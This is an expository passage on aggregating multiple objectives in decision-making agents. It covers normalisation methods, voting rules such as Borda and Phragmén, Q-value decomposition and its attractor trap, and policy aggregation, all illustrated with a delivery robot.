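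Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two general arguments. One starts with a theory that scores every option the same, and so has no influence on the choice. The further a theory's scores are from the nearest uniform set, the more influence it has. If this is measured as ordinary straight-line distance, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so equal influence requires equal variance. They admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure. If distance is instead the largest single difference in score, the same argument supports range normalisation.

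Their other argument comes from the study of voting power, and it assumes we know almost nothing about how the other theories will score the options. Suppose a theory receives a tiny amount of extra credence. The chance that this changes the choice from one option to another is proportional to the gap between the two options on the theory's scale. The benefit, by the theory's own standard, is that same gap, so the expected benefit is proportional to the gap squared. The average squared gap over all pairs of options is twice the variance, so theories benefit equally from the extra credence only if their variances are equal. If only the chance of changing the choice matters, the theories should instead have the same average gap.

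One could object that a theory cannot be treated unfairly, and that some theories simply have more at stake. The three philosophers disagree about whether an equal say is evidence of how theories really compare. They tentatively suggest that their method could combine goods with no common measure, such as welfare and the state of the environment. For a robot, an equal say is best understood as a starting point. If the designer first gives the objectives equal variance, a weight of 3 for safety has a definite meaning.

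### An option that nobody chooses

Normalisation can make the choice between two options depend on a third. Suppose again that option A scores (10, 0) and option B scores (0, 10) on two objectives weighted 0.55 and 0.45. After range normalisation, the better option on each objective gets 1 and the other gets 0, so A wins by 0.55 to 0.45. Adding option C, which scores (−10, 5), raises B's normalised score on the first objective from 0 to 0.5, because C now has the lowest score there. B then beats A by 0.725 to 0.55, although the original scores of A and B haven't changed.

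| Option | First objective | Second objective | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.725 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.225 |

B now wins by 0.725 to 0.55, although C comes last. C is so bad for the first objective that it doubles that objective's range, which halves the rescaled gap between A and B on that objective. The second objective's range stays the same. The rule therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, and someone who wanted B could get it by adding C to the list. Variance normalisation also reverses the ranking, giving A 0.1 and B −0.1 without C, but A 0.12 and B 0.55 with it.

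The problem is worse when the agent compares options two at a time. With two options, both methods keep only which one is better on each objective, so the rule becomes pairwise majority. The robot chose B from its three routes, but if the towpath closes, A beats B by two objectives to one. The other pairs also follow the majority, so the cycle returns even though the robot has exact measurements. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any method of this type that rescales the scores separately for each choice produces cycles in some cases.

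They therefore prefer to fix the scale once, based on all the choices the agent might face. In the example, if the first objective's scale always runs from −10 to 10 and the second's from 0 to 10, B wins whether or not C is available. A fixed scale also lets a choice matter more to one objective than to another. If two routes differ by one second, rescaling for that choice alone would make speed count as much as if they differed by an hour.

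The disadvantage is that the agent needs to know how scores are spread over choices it has never faced. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they are describing what makes a choice right, not a practical procedure. An engineer could estimate the spread from a year of trips, but the exchange rate between objectives would then depend on the trips recorded. In a hilly town, where energy use varies widely between routes, each watt-hour would count for less than in a flat one.

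### Theories that give only an order

Some moral theories only rank actions, so they have no amounts to rescale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), give Kant's ethics as a plausible example. It ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help someone in need, but it doesn't determine which gap is larger. Some earlier philosophers concluded that when theories can't be compared, a person should follow the most probable one.

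MacAskill and his co-authors disagree, and illustrate why with the case of a judge. She is very confident that a defendant is innocent, but a crowd outside will riot if she acquits him. She can convict (A), order a retrial (B) or acquit (C). She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks these A, B, C from best to worst, 34% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 31% in one that ranks them C, B, A. The most probable theory ranks convicting first, but the other two, which together have 65% of her credence, rank it last. MacAskill proposed the Borda count, weighted by credence. It gives A 70 points, B 134 and C 96, so she orders a retrial.

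Ranked pairs would also choose the retrial, because it beats both other options one-to-one. The three authors reject that whole family of methods because it can punish a theory for gaining credence. In their example, a military commander with four plans divides her credence among five theories:

| Share of credence | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D, A, B, C |
| 3 | D, A, C, B |
| 4 | B, C, D, A |
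| 1 | C, D, B, A |

Ranked pairs chooses D. If new arguments raise the last theory's share from 1 to 5, ranked pairs chooses B instead, which that theory ranks below D. The same increase changes the Borda count's choice from A, which that theory ranks lowest, to D.

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that Borda's equal steps between ranks implicitly assign amounts to theories that have none. The rule also ignores caution. If a person has 50% credence in the ranking A, B, C and 50% in C, B, A, all three options tie, although B is never worst. MacAskill and his co-authors reply that a person who maximises expected choiceworthiness is neutral about risk when theories provide amounts, and should be equally neutral when they provide only an order.

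A person may have credence both in theories that score options and in theories that only rank them. Borda points are numbers, so they can be scaled to the same variance as the other theories' scores and added to them. Ecoffet and Lehman, following MacAskill, recommend first merging the theories that share a unit into a single "virtual" theory. They then use variance normalisation in a learning agent.

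Merging objectives that share a unit before rescaling them can change the result if the agent rescales for one choice at a time. Suppose a robot must choose between A and B. Speed and energy use are both measured in money and have a weight of 0.3 each, while safety has a weight of 0.4 and only ranks the options. A is better by 10 cents on speed, B is better by 9 cents on energy use, and B is safer. If the robot rescales all three objectives separately, B wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If it merges speed and energy use first, A is better by one cent on the merged objective. Rescaling turns that cent into a full point with a weight of 0.6, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

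Borda also depends on how the agent counts its options. When the robot had five weighted objectives, its Borda winner was the towpath, C. A version of the count that allows ties gives an option one point for each option below it and subtracts one for each option above. The scores are then −6 for A, 2 for B and 4 for C. Suppose the map lists the two banks of the towpath as separate routes, and every objective is indifferent between them. Each bank still scores 4, but B's head-to-head win over the towpath now counts twice, which raises its score to 5, so the robot takes B, the footpath.

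MacAskill answers by giving each option a size, so that each bank counts as half a route. The towpath then wins again, but someone has to decide the sizes. Tarsney doubts that there is a natural way to do this without depending on irrelevant features, such as how finely a map divides a path. Variance normalisation faces a similar objection, because an extra copy of an option changes the mean and the spread. Range normalisation avoids this, because a copy changes neither the best score nor the worst. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* lists indifference to copies among the tests for normalisation methods.

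Tarsney suggests choosing from the McKelvey uncovered set. The test for membership is like the one that excluded Route D because another route beat both it and every route it beat. Copies of an option don't affect this test, because it doesn't count how many options each one beats. But when the robot's three routes form a cycle, the test excludes none of them.

Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, objects that Borda, variance normalisation and following the most probable theory can each recommend a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than the opposite series. Suppose a robot using Borda has three equally weighted objectives and can accept or refuse a detour at each of three junctions. The first detour changes the objectives' scores by +1, +1 and −3, the second by +1, −3 and +1, and the third by −3, +1 and +1. Each detour improves two of the three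 objectives' scores, so the robot accepts all of them and ends up one point worse off on every objective. Adding up scores on a fixed common scale would make it refuse all three, but if an objective only ranks the options, the robot can't tell that the loss on that objective is larger than the gains on the others.

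## What happens when the objectives vote on each action?

The robot that accepted three detours and lost a point on every objective had judged each detour separately. Many agents decide this way. Their objectives vote on the next action, the agent carries it out, and they vote again. Each vote is small because the robot compares a few turns instead of every route through the town, but no vote covers the whole trip.

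### Steering by vote

Rosenblatt's navigation system from the 1990s, the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (DAMN), chose steering commands by vote. Each module, such as the one for avoiding obstacles, gave every available command a vote between −1 (strongly against) and +1 (strongly in favour). A central program called the arbiter multiplied the votes by the modules' weights, added them up for each command, and chose the command with the highest total. Rosenblatt and Thorpe (1995), in *Combining Multiple Goals in a Behavior-Based Architecture*, report that vehicles using DAMN followed roads and drove across country while avoiding obstacles.

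Suppose the delivery robot comes to a bollard in the middle of the path. There is slightly more room on the left, but the destination lies to the right. Safety has a weight of 0.75 and speed has 0.25.

| Steering command | Safety's vote | Speed's vote | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20° left | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.625 |
| 10° left | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.375 |
| Straight on | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.625 |
| 10° right | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.175 |
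| 20° right | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.925 |

The robot turns 20° right. A simpler arbiter would average the modules' top choices. Safety's is 20° left and speed's is 20° right, so with equal weights the robot would drive straight into the bollard. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25 it would turn 10° left, which safety votes against. Rosenblatt (1997), in *DAMN*, describes the arbiter as choosing an action "without the need to average commands". It averages votes instead, so a module can vote against the middle option as well as for its top choice. To make the steering less jerky, DAMN also smoothed the totals of neighbouring commands and fitted a curve around the highest one, so the final command could fall slightly to one side of the winning option.

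The exact weights mattered little. A vehicle with weights of 0.75 for avoiding obstacles and 0.25 for seeking its goal reached its goals safely, and so did one with 0.9 and 0.1. The robot at the bollard also makes the same turn with either pair. One reason is that the strength of a module's votes already varied with the situation. The obstacle module voted more strongly against a turn that would cause an immediate crash than against one that would cause a crash several metres further on.

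DAMN used a different rule to choose the vehicle's speed. Each module set a maximum speed, and a second arbiter chose the lowest of these. Any module could therefore limit the vehicle's speed, whatever maximums the others set.

A DAMN module could also plan the rest of the route. For each steering command, one such module estimated the cost *w* of reaching the destination from a point a fixed distance ahead, and voted (*w*max − *w*) / (*w*max − *w*min). This is range normalisation, repeated at every vote, so the module has as much influence when the commands barely differ in *w* as when they differ greatly.

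*Continuous Preferences for Action Selection* (Everaere and Grislin-Le Strugeon, 2011) lets modules vote on ranges instead of a fixed list of commands. A module might propose any speed between 1 and 2 with any heading between 20° and 40°, and a module that concerns only speed could propose every heading. The modules then remove unacceptable values from the proposals, so an obstacle can split one range into two. They rank what remains, and an unweighted Borda count determines the winner. Each module may make only one proposal, because a module could otherwise win by adding slight variations on its own. Such near-copies can change a Borda result, as the two banks of the towpath did.

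In a simulation, six versions of the agent crossed a grid to reach a target. Obstacles filled a quarter of the cells, and between 5% and 25% of the obstacles moved at each step. Over 200 runs per setting, the agents that used ranges were stuck for fewer steps but took longer to make each decision. The version that got stuck most often allowed each module a single exact value. This is evidence that ranges help an agent that already votes. The experiment did not test whether voting beats other methods, since all six versions used the Borda count.

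### Adding up Q-values

A vote for a turn need not measure anything in particular, whereas a Q-value estimates the return from an action and everything that follows it. In 2003 Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed that each objective should learn its own Q-values from its own reward. At every step it reports a Q-value for each possible action, and an arbiter takes the action with the largest sum. With weights, the sum for action *a* in state *s* is

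Q(*s*, *a*) = *w*₁Q₁(*s*, *a*) + *w*₂Q₂(*s*, *a*) + … + *w*ₙQₙ(*s*, *a*)

The result of the vote depends on which later actions each objective's value estimates assume. The arbiter chooses those actions, and it has to consider all the objectives. If each objective's values are learned by Q-learning, however, they assume that the agent will do whatever is best for that objective from then on, because Q-learning estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q-value available in the next state.

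*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which this assumption paralyses the agent. Suppose the robot must collect three equally valuable parcels, which lie the same distance to its north, east and west. It cannot move diagonally, so a step towards one parcel is a step away from the other two. Each objective is to collect a different parcel, and the discount factor is 0.9.

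Each objective's score for waiting one step is calculated as if the robot will then head straight for that objective's parcel. If each of these scores is 1, waiting scores 3 in total. Moving north instead lets the robot reach the northern parcel one step sooner than if it had waited, so the score for that parcel is 1/0.9 = 1.11. The move also takes the robot one step further from each of the other parcels, so their scores are 0.9 each.

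| Action | Northern parcel | Eastern parcel | Western parcel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Move north | 1.11 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.91 |

Moving east or west also scores 2.91, so the robot waits. Nothing has changed at the next step, so it waits again, and this repeats forever. If the parcels are two moves away and each gives a reward of 1, the actual Q-values are 2.43 for waiting and 2.36 for moving. Pushing the robot one step north wouldn't help either, because going back would then have the highest total.

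Each objective's estimate is correct for what it could achieve alone, but their sum is too high because the robot can't carry out all three plans together. With each parcel two moves away, the estimates add up to 2.7, but the robot can at best reach the parcels on its second, sixth and tenth moves, for a return of 0.9 + 0.59 + 0.39 = 1.88. In general, the sum of each objective's best result is at least as large as the best result for the sum, and the two differ where the best next action is not the same for every objective.

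Laroche and colleagues call a state like this an attractor. They compare it with Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it can't choose between food and water. They note that a coin toss would break the donkey's tie but wouldn't help the robot, because waiting scores strictly higher than any move.

With three parcels, the trap exists for every discount factor between 0.5 and 1. With two parcels in opposite directions, it disappears because moving scores 2.01 and waiting scores 2. Two goals are still enough to create the trap if reaching one ends the task. Suppose the robot can immediately deliver either of two parcels for a reward of 1, but not both. Delivering scores 1, while waiting scores 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8.

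Laroche and colleagues prove that a task has no attractors if, for every objective, no action is worse than losing a turn. A machine that schedules jobs can meet this condition, because working on one job needn't undo another, but a robot that moves around usually can't. For robots that can reverse every move and never receive a negative reward, a low enough discount factor also rules out attractors. With four possible actions, one third or less is always low enough. But a low discount factor makes the agent short-sighted. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value, and at one third it keeps less than 0.002%.

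### Evaluating the policy the agent follows

The better repair is for each objective to evaluate what the agent will really do. Sarsa, a learning method named after the sequence "state, action, reward, state, action", does this. Where Q-learning uses the highest Q-value in the next state, Sarsa uses the Q-value of the action that the agent takes there:

- Q-learning: *r*ⱼ + γ max Qⱼ(*s*′, *a*′), where each objective *j* picks its own best *a*′
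- Sarsa: *r*ⱼ + γ Qⱼ(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the arbiter's choice for every objective

Russell and Zimdars report that Sarsa leads to the best overall policy and Q-learning to a worse one. With Sarsa, all the objectives refer to the same next action, so their weighted values add up to the value of the combined reward. The arbiter chooses the action that maximises this sum, which is the standard condition for an optimal policy in a problem with one reward.

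If the robot waits for ever, an objective that uses Sarsa learns that waiting is worth 0, because its parcel never arrives. But the robot occasionally tries other moves, and when these take it to a parcel, the values of the moves that led there rise. Once the values settle, setting off towards a parcel scores 1.88. Waiting one step and then setting off scores 0.9 × 1.88 = 1.69, so the robot moves.

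With this repair, the agent behaves like one that learned from a single weighted sum of rewards. It therefore has the same limits, such as passing over a balanced policy in favour of two extremes. Keeping separate Q-values can still make learning much easier. Laroche and colleagues used a game like Pac-Man, with about 10²⁸ states, in which an agent collects up to 75 fruits in a maze while two ghosts roam. An objective that concerns a single fruit depends only on which of 76 positions the agent occupies and whether the fruit is still there, which makes 152 states.

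But an objective that observes so little can't tell where the other fruits will draw the agent next, so it has to guess the arbiter's choice. The proof no longer applies, because it requires every objective to observe the full state. In the experiments, the method still reached a near-optimal policy within 10 rounds of training at a discount factor of 0.9, although it had some trouble collecting the last fruits. When each objective assumed it had full control at the same discount factor, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It barely outscored a simple learner with a single set of Q-values.

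Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 also got the agent moving, and this agent finished games about 20 turns sooner than the one that evaluated its real policy. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards, the agent that evaluated its real policy did better, even when its noise had 100 times the variance of the other agent's. At 0.4, the reward from a distant fruit shrinks so much that the noise hides it.

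Another option is to compute each objective's votes as if all later actions will be random. This never creates an attractor, but it makes the agent timid. For example, the agent would avoid a bridge because taking random steps on it would probably make the agent fall off.

When Ecoffet and Lehman trained an agent on several moral theories, they used Sarsa for the same reason, since Q-learning would have made each theory's values unrealistically optimistic. To normalise variance, they measure the spread of each theory's Q-values across all the states the agent visits. A theory therefore has little influence where little is at stake for it, unlike DAMN's route planner. But the states an agent visits depend on its policy, which in turn depends on the rescaled values. The method settles on a policy if the spreads settle, as they did in the experiments.

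### When every vote is reasonable and the plan is not

The objectives can also vote on an action without reporting any Q-values, and a majority vote at each step can then produce a plan that every objective ranks last. Suppose the robot's route passes three toll bypasses. At each one it can take the bypass (1) or stay on the ordinary road (0), and it has enough credit for two tolls. If it enters all three, it gets stuck at the last barrier and the parcel never arrives. The bypasses save different amounts of time, energy and risk, so the objectives have different favourite plans:

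| Objective | First bypass | Second bypass | Third bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Energy use | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each objective votes on every action according to its favourite plan and wins two of the three votes. The robot then follows 111, the only plan that leaves it stranded.

The votes fail because the value of the third bypass depends on what the robot did at the first two. If the objectives vote in order and take earlier results into account, they all vote to stay on the ordinary road at the third junction, because the robot has no credit left. The robot then follows 110, the route speed ranks highest. But if it had met the third bypass before the second, the same procedure would have produced 101, the route safety ranks highest, so the layout of the town determines which objective gets its preferred route. Looking ahead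 to later votes doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the far-sighted robot in the earlier series of trades accepted a Pareto-dominated route.

Adding Q-values avoids the trap if each objective's Q-values are for the policy the robot follows and account for the remaining credit. The plan that strands the robot then has the lowest sum, so the arbiter won't choose it. If the Q-values don't account for the credit, the problem can return. If there are few enough complete plans or policies, the agent could instead have the objectives rank them.

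### Traffic lights that count votes

In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) tested two ways of weighting objectives at every step. They simulated a crossing of two one-way roads and trained two neural networks to estimate Q-values. One network's reward fell as cars stopped more often, and the other's fell as cars waited longer. Every five seconds, the drivers approaching the lights voted for fewer stops or shorter waits, and the controller either kept the lights as they were or switched them.

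The votes set the weights of the two networks. Under majority weighting, the objective with more votes gets a weight of 1 and the other gets 0. Under proportional weighting, each gets its share of the votes. Suppose six of ten drivers want fewer stops and four want less waiting. The stops network scores keeping the lights at 0.55 and switching at 0.45, while the waiting network scores them at 0.1 and 0.9. Majority weighting keeps the lights, because only the stops network counts. Proportional weighting gives 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.37 for keeping them and 0.63 for switching, so the lights switch. The minority gets the action it prefers because the choice matters much more for waiting than for stops.

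Half of all drivers preferred fewer stops and half preferred shorter waits, but the balance among those at the crossing kept changing. The experiment covered six traffic levels, from 17 to 64 cars, with 100 simulated one-hour runs at each. On its own, the network for minimising stops learned never to switch the lights, so hardly any cars had to stop but those on one road waited indefinitely. The network for minimising waits switched constantly, which kept waits close to zero but caused many stops. Both voting methods produced a compromise between stops and waiting.

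Proportional weighting did better than majority weighting at four of the six levels. The two were equal with 22 cars on each road. With 32 on each road, proportional weighting caused fewer stops but longer waits, so neither was better overall.

The comparison with networks trained on one combined reward was less clear. In light traffic, a network whose reward was based on the product of the two measures beat proportional voting on both stops and waits. In heavy traffic, proportional voting roughly matched the better combined-reward network on each measure, and each of those networks did badly on the other measure. Using the weighted sum of stops and waits as the reward led to almost no stops but very long waits, much like the stops network alone.

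Korecki and colleagues tested only two objectives, at one simulated crossing, with drivers' preferences split evenly, so the advantage of proportional weighting may not carry over to other settings. Two features of the design could also distort the result. First, each network trained as though it alone would control the lights, the same assumption that made the robot wait for ever. Second, softmax, the method used to put the Q-values on a common scale, still depends on their units. Given two Q-values, it scores the first as e^Q₁ / (e^Q₁ + e^Q₂) and the second in the same way. If switching is better by 6 when the network measures waiting in seconds, switching gets a score of 0.998. In minutes, the gap is 0.1 and the score is 0.525, so the waiting network would lose most of its influence just because the units changed.

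### Rules that remember earlier votes

Proportional weighting uses only the current vote, and it needs scores. If a simple majority decides every step, a fixed group with 51% of the weight can win every decision. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study rules that use past results to give every group its share over time. In each round, voters mark the options they approve. If a group has 40% of the voters and its members all approve a common option in every round, it should get its way in at least 40% of the rounds. If its members agree in only half the rounds, a stronger requirement entitles them to half that share, or 20% of all rounds.

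One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, descends from a method that the mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén proposed in 1894. Each decision adds a load of 1, which falls on the objectives that supported it, and loads accumulate over the rounds. In every round, the rule adds 1 to the combined load of each option's supporters and divides the result equally among them. It picks the option with the lowest load per supporter. Objectives that have won less carry less load, which makes it easier for them to win the next round.

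Suppose speed has weight 3 and approves only the main road, while safety has weight 2 and approves only the footpath. Each unit of weight counts as one voter. Choosing the main road adds 1/3 to the total of each of speed's three voters, and choosing the footpath adds 1/2 to the total of each of safety's two.

| Trip | Speed's total if it wins | Safety's total if it wins | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
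| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Main road |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Footpath |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | Main road |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Tie |

The route that loses the tie wins the fifth trip. The robot therefore takes the main road three times and the footpath twice, in line with the weights, whereas majority voting would choose the main road every time. The rule also favours routes that both objectives approve. If both approved the towpath, it would cost each of the five voters only 0.2 per trip, and the robot would take it every time.

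Chandak and colleagues distinguish two standards for whether a group of voters gets its share of decisions. Suppose there are eight rounds and four voters, and two of the voters always approve option *a*. The first also approves *b*, and the second also approves *c*. As half of the voters, they are entitled to four decisions. Suppose the rule picks *b* twice, *c* twice, and options neither of them approves in the other four rounds. Four decisions then have the approval of at least one of the two voters, but each voter approves only two. This outcome meets the weaker standard but not the stronger one, which requires at least one member of the group to approve four decisions.

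Sequential Phragmén meets the weaker standard, even for groups that agree only in some rounds, and requires no information about later rounds. The Method of Equal Shares meets the stronger standard for groups that agree in every round, but requires the total number of rounds in advance. Proportional Approval Voting meets the stronger standard even for groups that agree only in some rounds, but requires all the votes before the first decision. How many trips a delivery robot has left is rarely known, let alone how its objectives will rank the routes on each one, so Sequential Phragmén is the only one of the three that suits it.

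To test their rules, Chandak and colleagues trained a separate model on each country's answers to a large survey of moral dilemmas and had the models vote on new dilemmas. When the countries' preferences differed enough, proportional rules distributed satisfaction more fairly than a single model trained on everyone's answers. Chandak and colleagues also suggest that an agent unsure which moral theory is right could use such rules, giving each theory a share of the votes that matches the agent's credence in it.

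It is less clear that a robot's objectives should take turns. Losing ten votes in a row isn't unfair to an objective like speed, and a safety officer would hardly accept a robot taking a dangerous road on three trips out of five because it took the footpath on the other two. Approval votes also don't reflect how much is at stake, so the robot might take the safer route on a quiet morning and the more dangerous one at rush hour. An agent could let its objectives save votes for the decisions that matter most, although this could reward tactical voting.

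Memory does not prevent a bad combination of decisions either. Chandak and colleagues note that their model does not fit precisely when decisions depend on each other, though voters can adjust their approvals as the results come in. If the robot's three objectives keep voting for their favourite plans at the toll bypasses, Sequential Phragmén chooses 111, as the majority did. Each objective gets the choice it voted for at two of the three junctions, but the robot is stuck at the last barrier.

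## What happens when the objectives vote on whole policies?

The robot got stuck at the third toll barrier because its objectives voted on each bypass separately. Three yes-or-no choices give only eight possible plans, so the objectives could have ranked whole plans instead. Every objective would have ranked plan 111 last, because it is the only plan that strands the robot, so any voting rule that satisfies weak Pareto would have rejected it.

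Ranking whole plans also helps the robot that accepted three detours and lost a point on every objective. In this table, a plan gets one Borda point for each plan an objective ranks below it.

| Plan | Change on each objective | Borda points |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every detour | 0, 0, 0 | 12 |
| Accept only the first | +1, +1, −3 | 10 |
| Accept only the first two | +2, −2, −2 | 9 |
| Accept all three | −1, −1, −1 | 9 |

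The other plans with one detour also get 10 points and the other plans with two get 9, so the robot refuses all three detours. The choice of rule still matters, because pairwise majority produces a cycle again. The first detour beats none, the first two beat the first alone, and all three beat the first two, yet every objective prefers none to all three. The Borda result answers Gustafsson's objection only for a robot that knows in advance which detours it will meet.

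A policy covers the cases a plan leaves out, but there are far too many policies to rank. An agent with k actions in each of n states has kⁿ policies that never act at random. The town with ten junctions and three turns at each had 59,049. With twenty junctions it would have about 3.5 billion, and there are infinitely many policies that do act at random.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids listing the policies by treating them as points in a geometric shape and measuring volumes instead of counting ranks. The paper's voters are people with different reward functions, but the mathematics is the same if each reward function belongs to an objective.

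### Policies as frequencies

The state-action frequency *d*(*s*, *a*) is the long-run share of steps in which the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a*. If later rewards are discounted, later steps count for less in this share. A policy's average reward on objective *i* is then a weighted sum of its frequencies:

*J*ᵢ = Σ *d*(*s*, *a*) × *r*ᵢ(*s*, *a*)

This holds when the reward depends only on the current state and action, and not on the history.

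The frequencies can't be negative, they must add up to 1, and the agent must leave each state as often as it arrives there. (With discounting, the last condition also has a term for where the agent starts.) These conditions are all linear, so the possible lists of frequencies form a shape with flat faces and no dents. Each point in the shape determines a policy. If the robot is at a junction in 10% of its steps and turns left there in 4% of all its steps, its policy there is to turn left with probability 0.4.

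The simplest case has one state. Suppose the robot picks Route A, B or C at the depot and makes no other decisions. A policy is then three shares of trips that add up to 1, and the possible policies form a triangle. Its corners are the policies that always take the same route, and its centre is the policy that takes each route on a third of trips.

### From rank to share

In an ordinary election, an option's rank depends on how many options a voter places below it. Alamdari and colleagues replace that count with the share of the shape's volume that an objective places below a policy. This share is the chance that the objective ranks the policy above one drawn at random from the shape.

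The robot's policies form a triangle, so the volume is an area. Always taking the footpath, B, averages 12 minutes. So does taking the 10-minute main road, A, on 80% of trips and the 20-minute towpath on 20%. All policies that average 12 minutes lie on the straight line between those two points. The faster policies lie on A's side of the line and fill 20% of the triangle. On speed, "always B" therefore ranks above 80% of all policies.

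Converting minutes to seconds would relabel that line without moving it. More generally, multiplying an objective's rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the order of the policies, so every share stays the same. Voting on policies therefore avoids the problem of units that affected the raw sums of minutes, close calls and watt-hours. But, like rescaling the scores for one choice at a time, it also removes any information about how much is at stake.

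### Rebuilding the voting rules

In approval voting, an objective approves a policy if it ranks the policy above at least a share α of all policies, and the policy with the most approvals wins. With α = 80%, speed and safety approve "always B" but energy use does not. Plurality voting is the special case α = 100%, where each objective approves only its favourites.

The Borda count adds up the shares. For the robot, the policy with the highest total takes the footpath on about 90% of trips and the main road on about 10%.

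| Policy | Speed | Safety | Energy use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 80% | 100% | 0% | 1.80 |
| 90% B, 10% A | 84% | 97.5% | 0.6% | 1.82 |
| 34.2% A, 33.5% B, 32.3% C | 47% | 47% | 47% | 1.40 |

So Borda can leave one objective with almost nothing, even when it ranks whole policies.

The proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981, gives more protection. It consists of the policies that no group of objectives blocks. A group with x% of the objectives can veto x% of the policies. More exactly, the group blocks a policy if all its members prefer the same set of policies to that one, and the set fills more than (100 − x)% of the shape. With three equally weighted objectives, each can block any policy in its own worst third, and two can block a policy together if both prefer the same set of policies to it and that set fills more than a third of the shape. A designer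 could give safety more veto power than the other objectives. Rossi (2026), in *Regularizing the Veto Core*, describes a general version for finite lists of options, in which both voters and options can have unequal weights.

Alamdari and colleagues find a policy in the core by adapting a procedure from federated learning, in which several parties train one model together. The procedure takes each of the *n* objectives in turn and removes the part of the remaining shape that the objective ranks lowest, taking slightly less than 1/*n* of the original volume each time. It then picks the remaining policy with the highest total return. Because this last step adds returns across objectives, the returns have to be normalised, or the choice will again depend on their units.

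The order of the turns can matter a lot. Suppose three objectives each favour a different route and are indifferent between the other two. The first removes every policy that takes its route on less than about 18% of trips. The second can then remove every policy that takes its own route on less than 24%, which leaves 58% for the third. The objective that goes last does best, even though all three have used equal veto power and the result is in the core.

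Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, found a simpler method. It samples options, then repeatedly picks a voter at random and deletes that voter's least favourite remaining option until one is left. With high probability the last option is close to the core, and the number of samples needed depends on the precision required, not on the number of voters. A robot could do this with random policies, but it could only choose a policy it sampled, and a good policy may be too rare to appear in the sample.

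### A guarantee for every objective

Quantile fairness measures how well a policy does for the objective that ranks it lowest. A policy is *q*-quantile fair if every objective ranks it above at least a share *q* of all policies. The max-quantile rule applies max-min to these shares by choosing a policy with the highest possible *q*. In the robot's case, the chosen policy uses each route on about a third of trips, and every objective ranks it above about 47% of the others.

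Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that every objective ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies, measured by volume. The policy at the shape's centre of gravity achieves this. Since an objective's average reward is a weighted sum of frequencies, the policies it ranks equal to this one lie on a flat surface through the centre. In 1960 Branko Grünbaum proved that a flat cut through the centre of gravity of any shape without dents leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. One of those sides contains the policies that the objective ranks lower, so the same policy works for all the objectives, however many there are.

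In a triangle, the worst cut through the centre runs parallel to one edge. It leaves a smaller triangle with two thirds of the original height and therefore 4/9 of the area. In *k* dimensions the worst-case fraction is (*k*/(*k* + 1))ᵏ, which falls towards 1/e as *k* grows.

The bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose each of three objectives penalises a different route and scores the other two equally. Any policy must use some route on at least a third of trips, and the objective that penalises that route ranks the policy above at most 4/9 of the triangle. In the published proof, each objective rewards one route instead, but then all three rank an even split above more than 4/9 of the triangle, so the rewards in the example need to be reversed.

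The idea of quantile fairness comes from *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023), in which Yakov Babichenko and colleagues divided indivisible items among people. Their general guarantee was half as large as the one for policies, and it depended on the Erdős Matching Conjecture, an unproved claim about families of sets. The problem is easier for policies because an agent can mix smoothly between them.

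The centre of gravity doesn't depend on which policies the objectives rank highly, so there may be a much better policy. To find one, the max-quantile rule tries a value of *q* and calculates the return each objective needs to reach *q*. A linear program, a standard calculation for shapes with flat faces, then checks whether any policy achieves all those returns. If one does, the rule tries a higher *q*, and otherwise a lower one.

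### How hard are the rules to compute?

With many voters, plurality is hard even to approximate. Alamdari and colleagues show this by turning another hard problem into a vote on policies. Suppose some guests at a party have quarrelled, and the host wants the largest group of guests who haven't quarrelled with each other. Each quarrel becomes a state with two actions, one for each guest involved, and each guest gets a reward whenever the policy picks their action. A policy is a guest's favourite only if it picks their action in all their quarrels. No policy can therefore be the favourite of two guests who have quarrelled, so finding the plurality winner means finding the host's largest group.

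This problem is NP-hard, so no fast method can solve every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. If that conjecture is true, no fast method can even guarantee a result within a factor of roughly √*n* of the highest number of approvals, where *n* is the number of voters. Approval is also NP-hard for any bar above 7/8. It is easy for bars at or below 1/e, because some policy wins every objective's approval. The results don't cover bars in between.

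The difficulty comes from the number of voters, so it hardly affects an agent with a few objectives. Three objectives form seven groups, and a linear program can check for each group whether one policy satisfies all the objectives in it. Ten objectives form 1,023 groups, which is still manageable. But the calculation needs a full model of the environment, and Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of states, actions or voters will require better algorithms.

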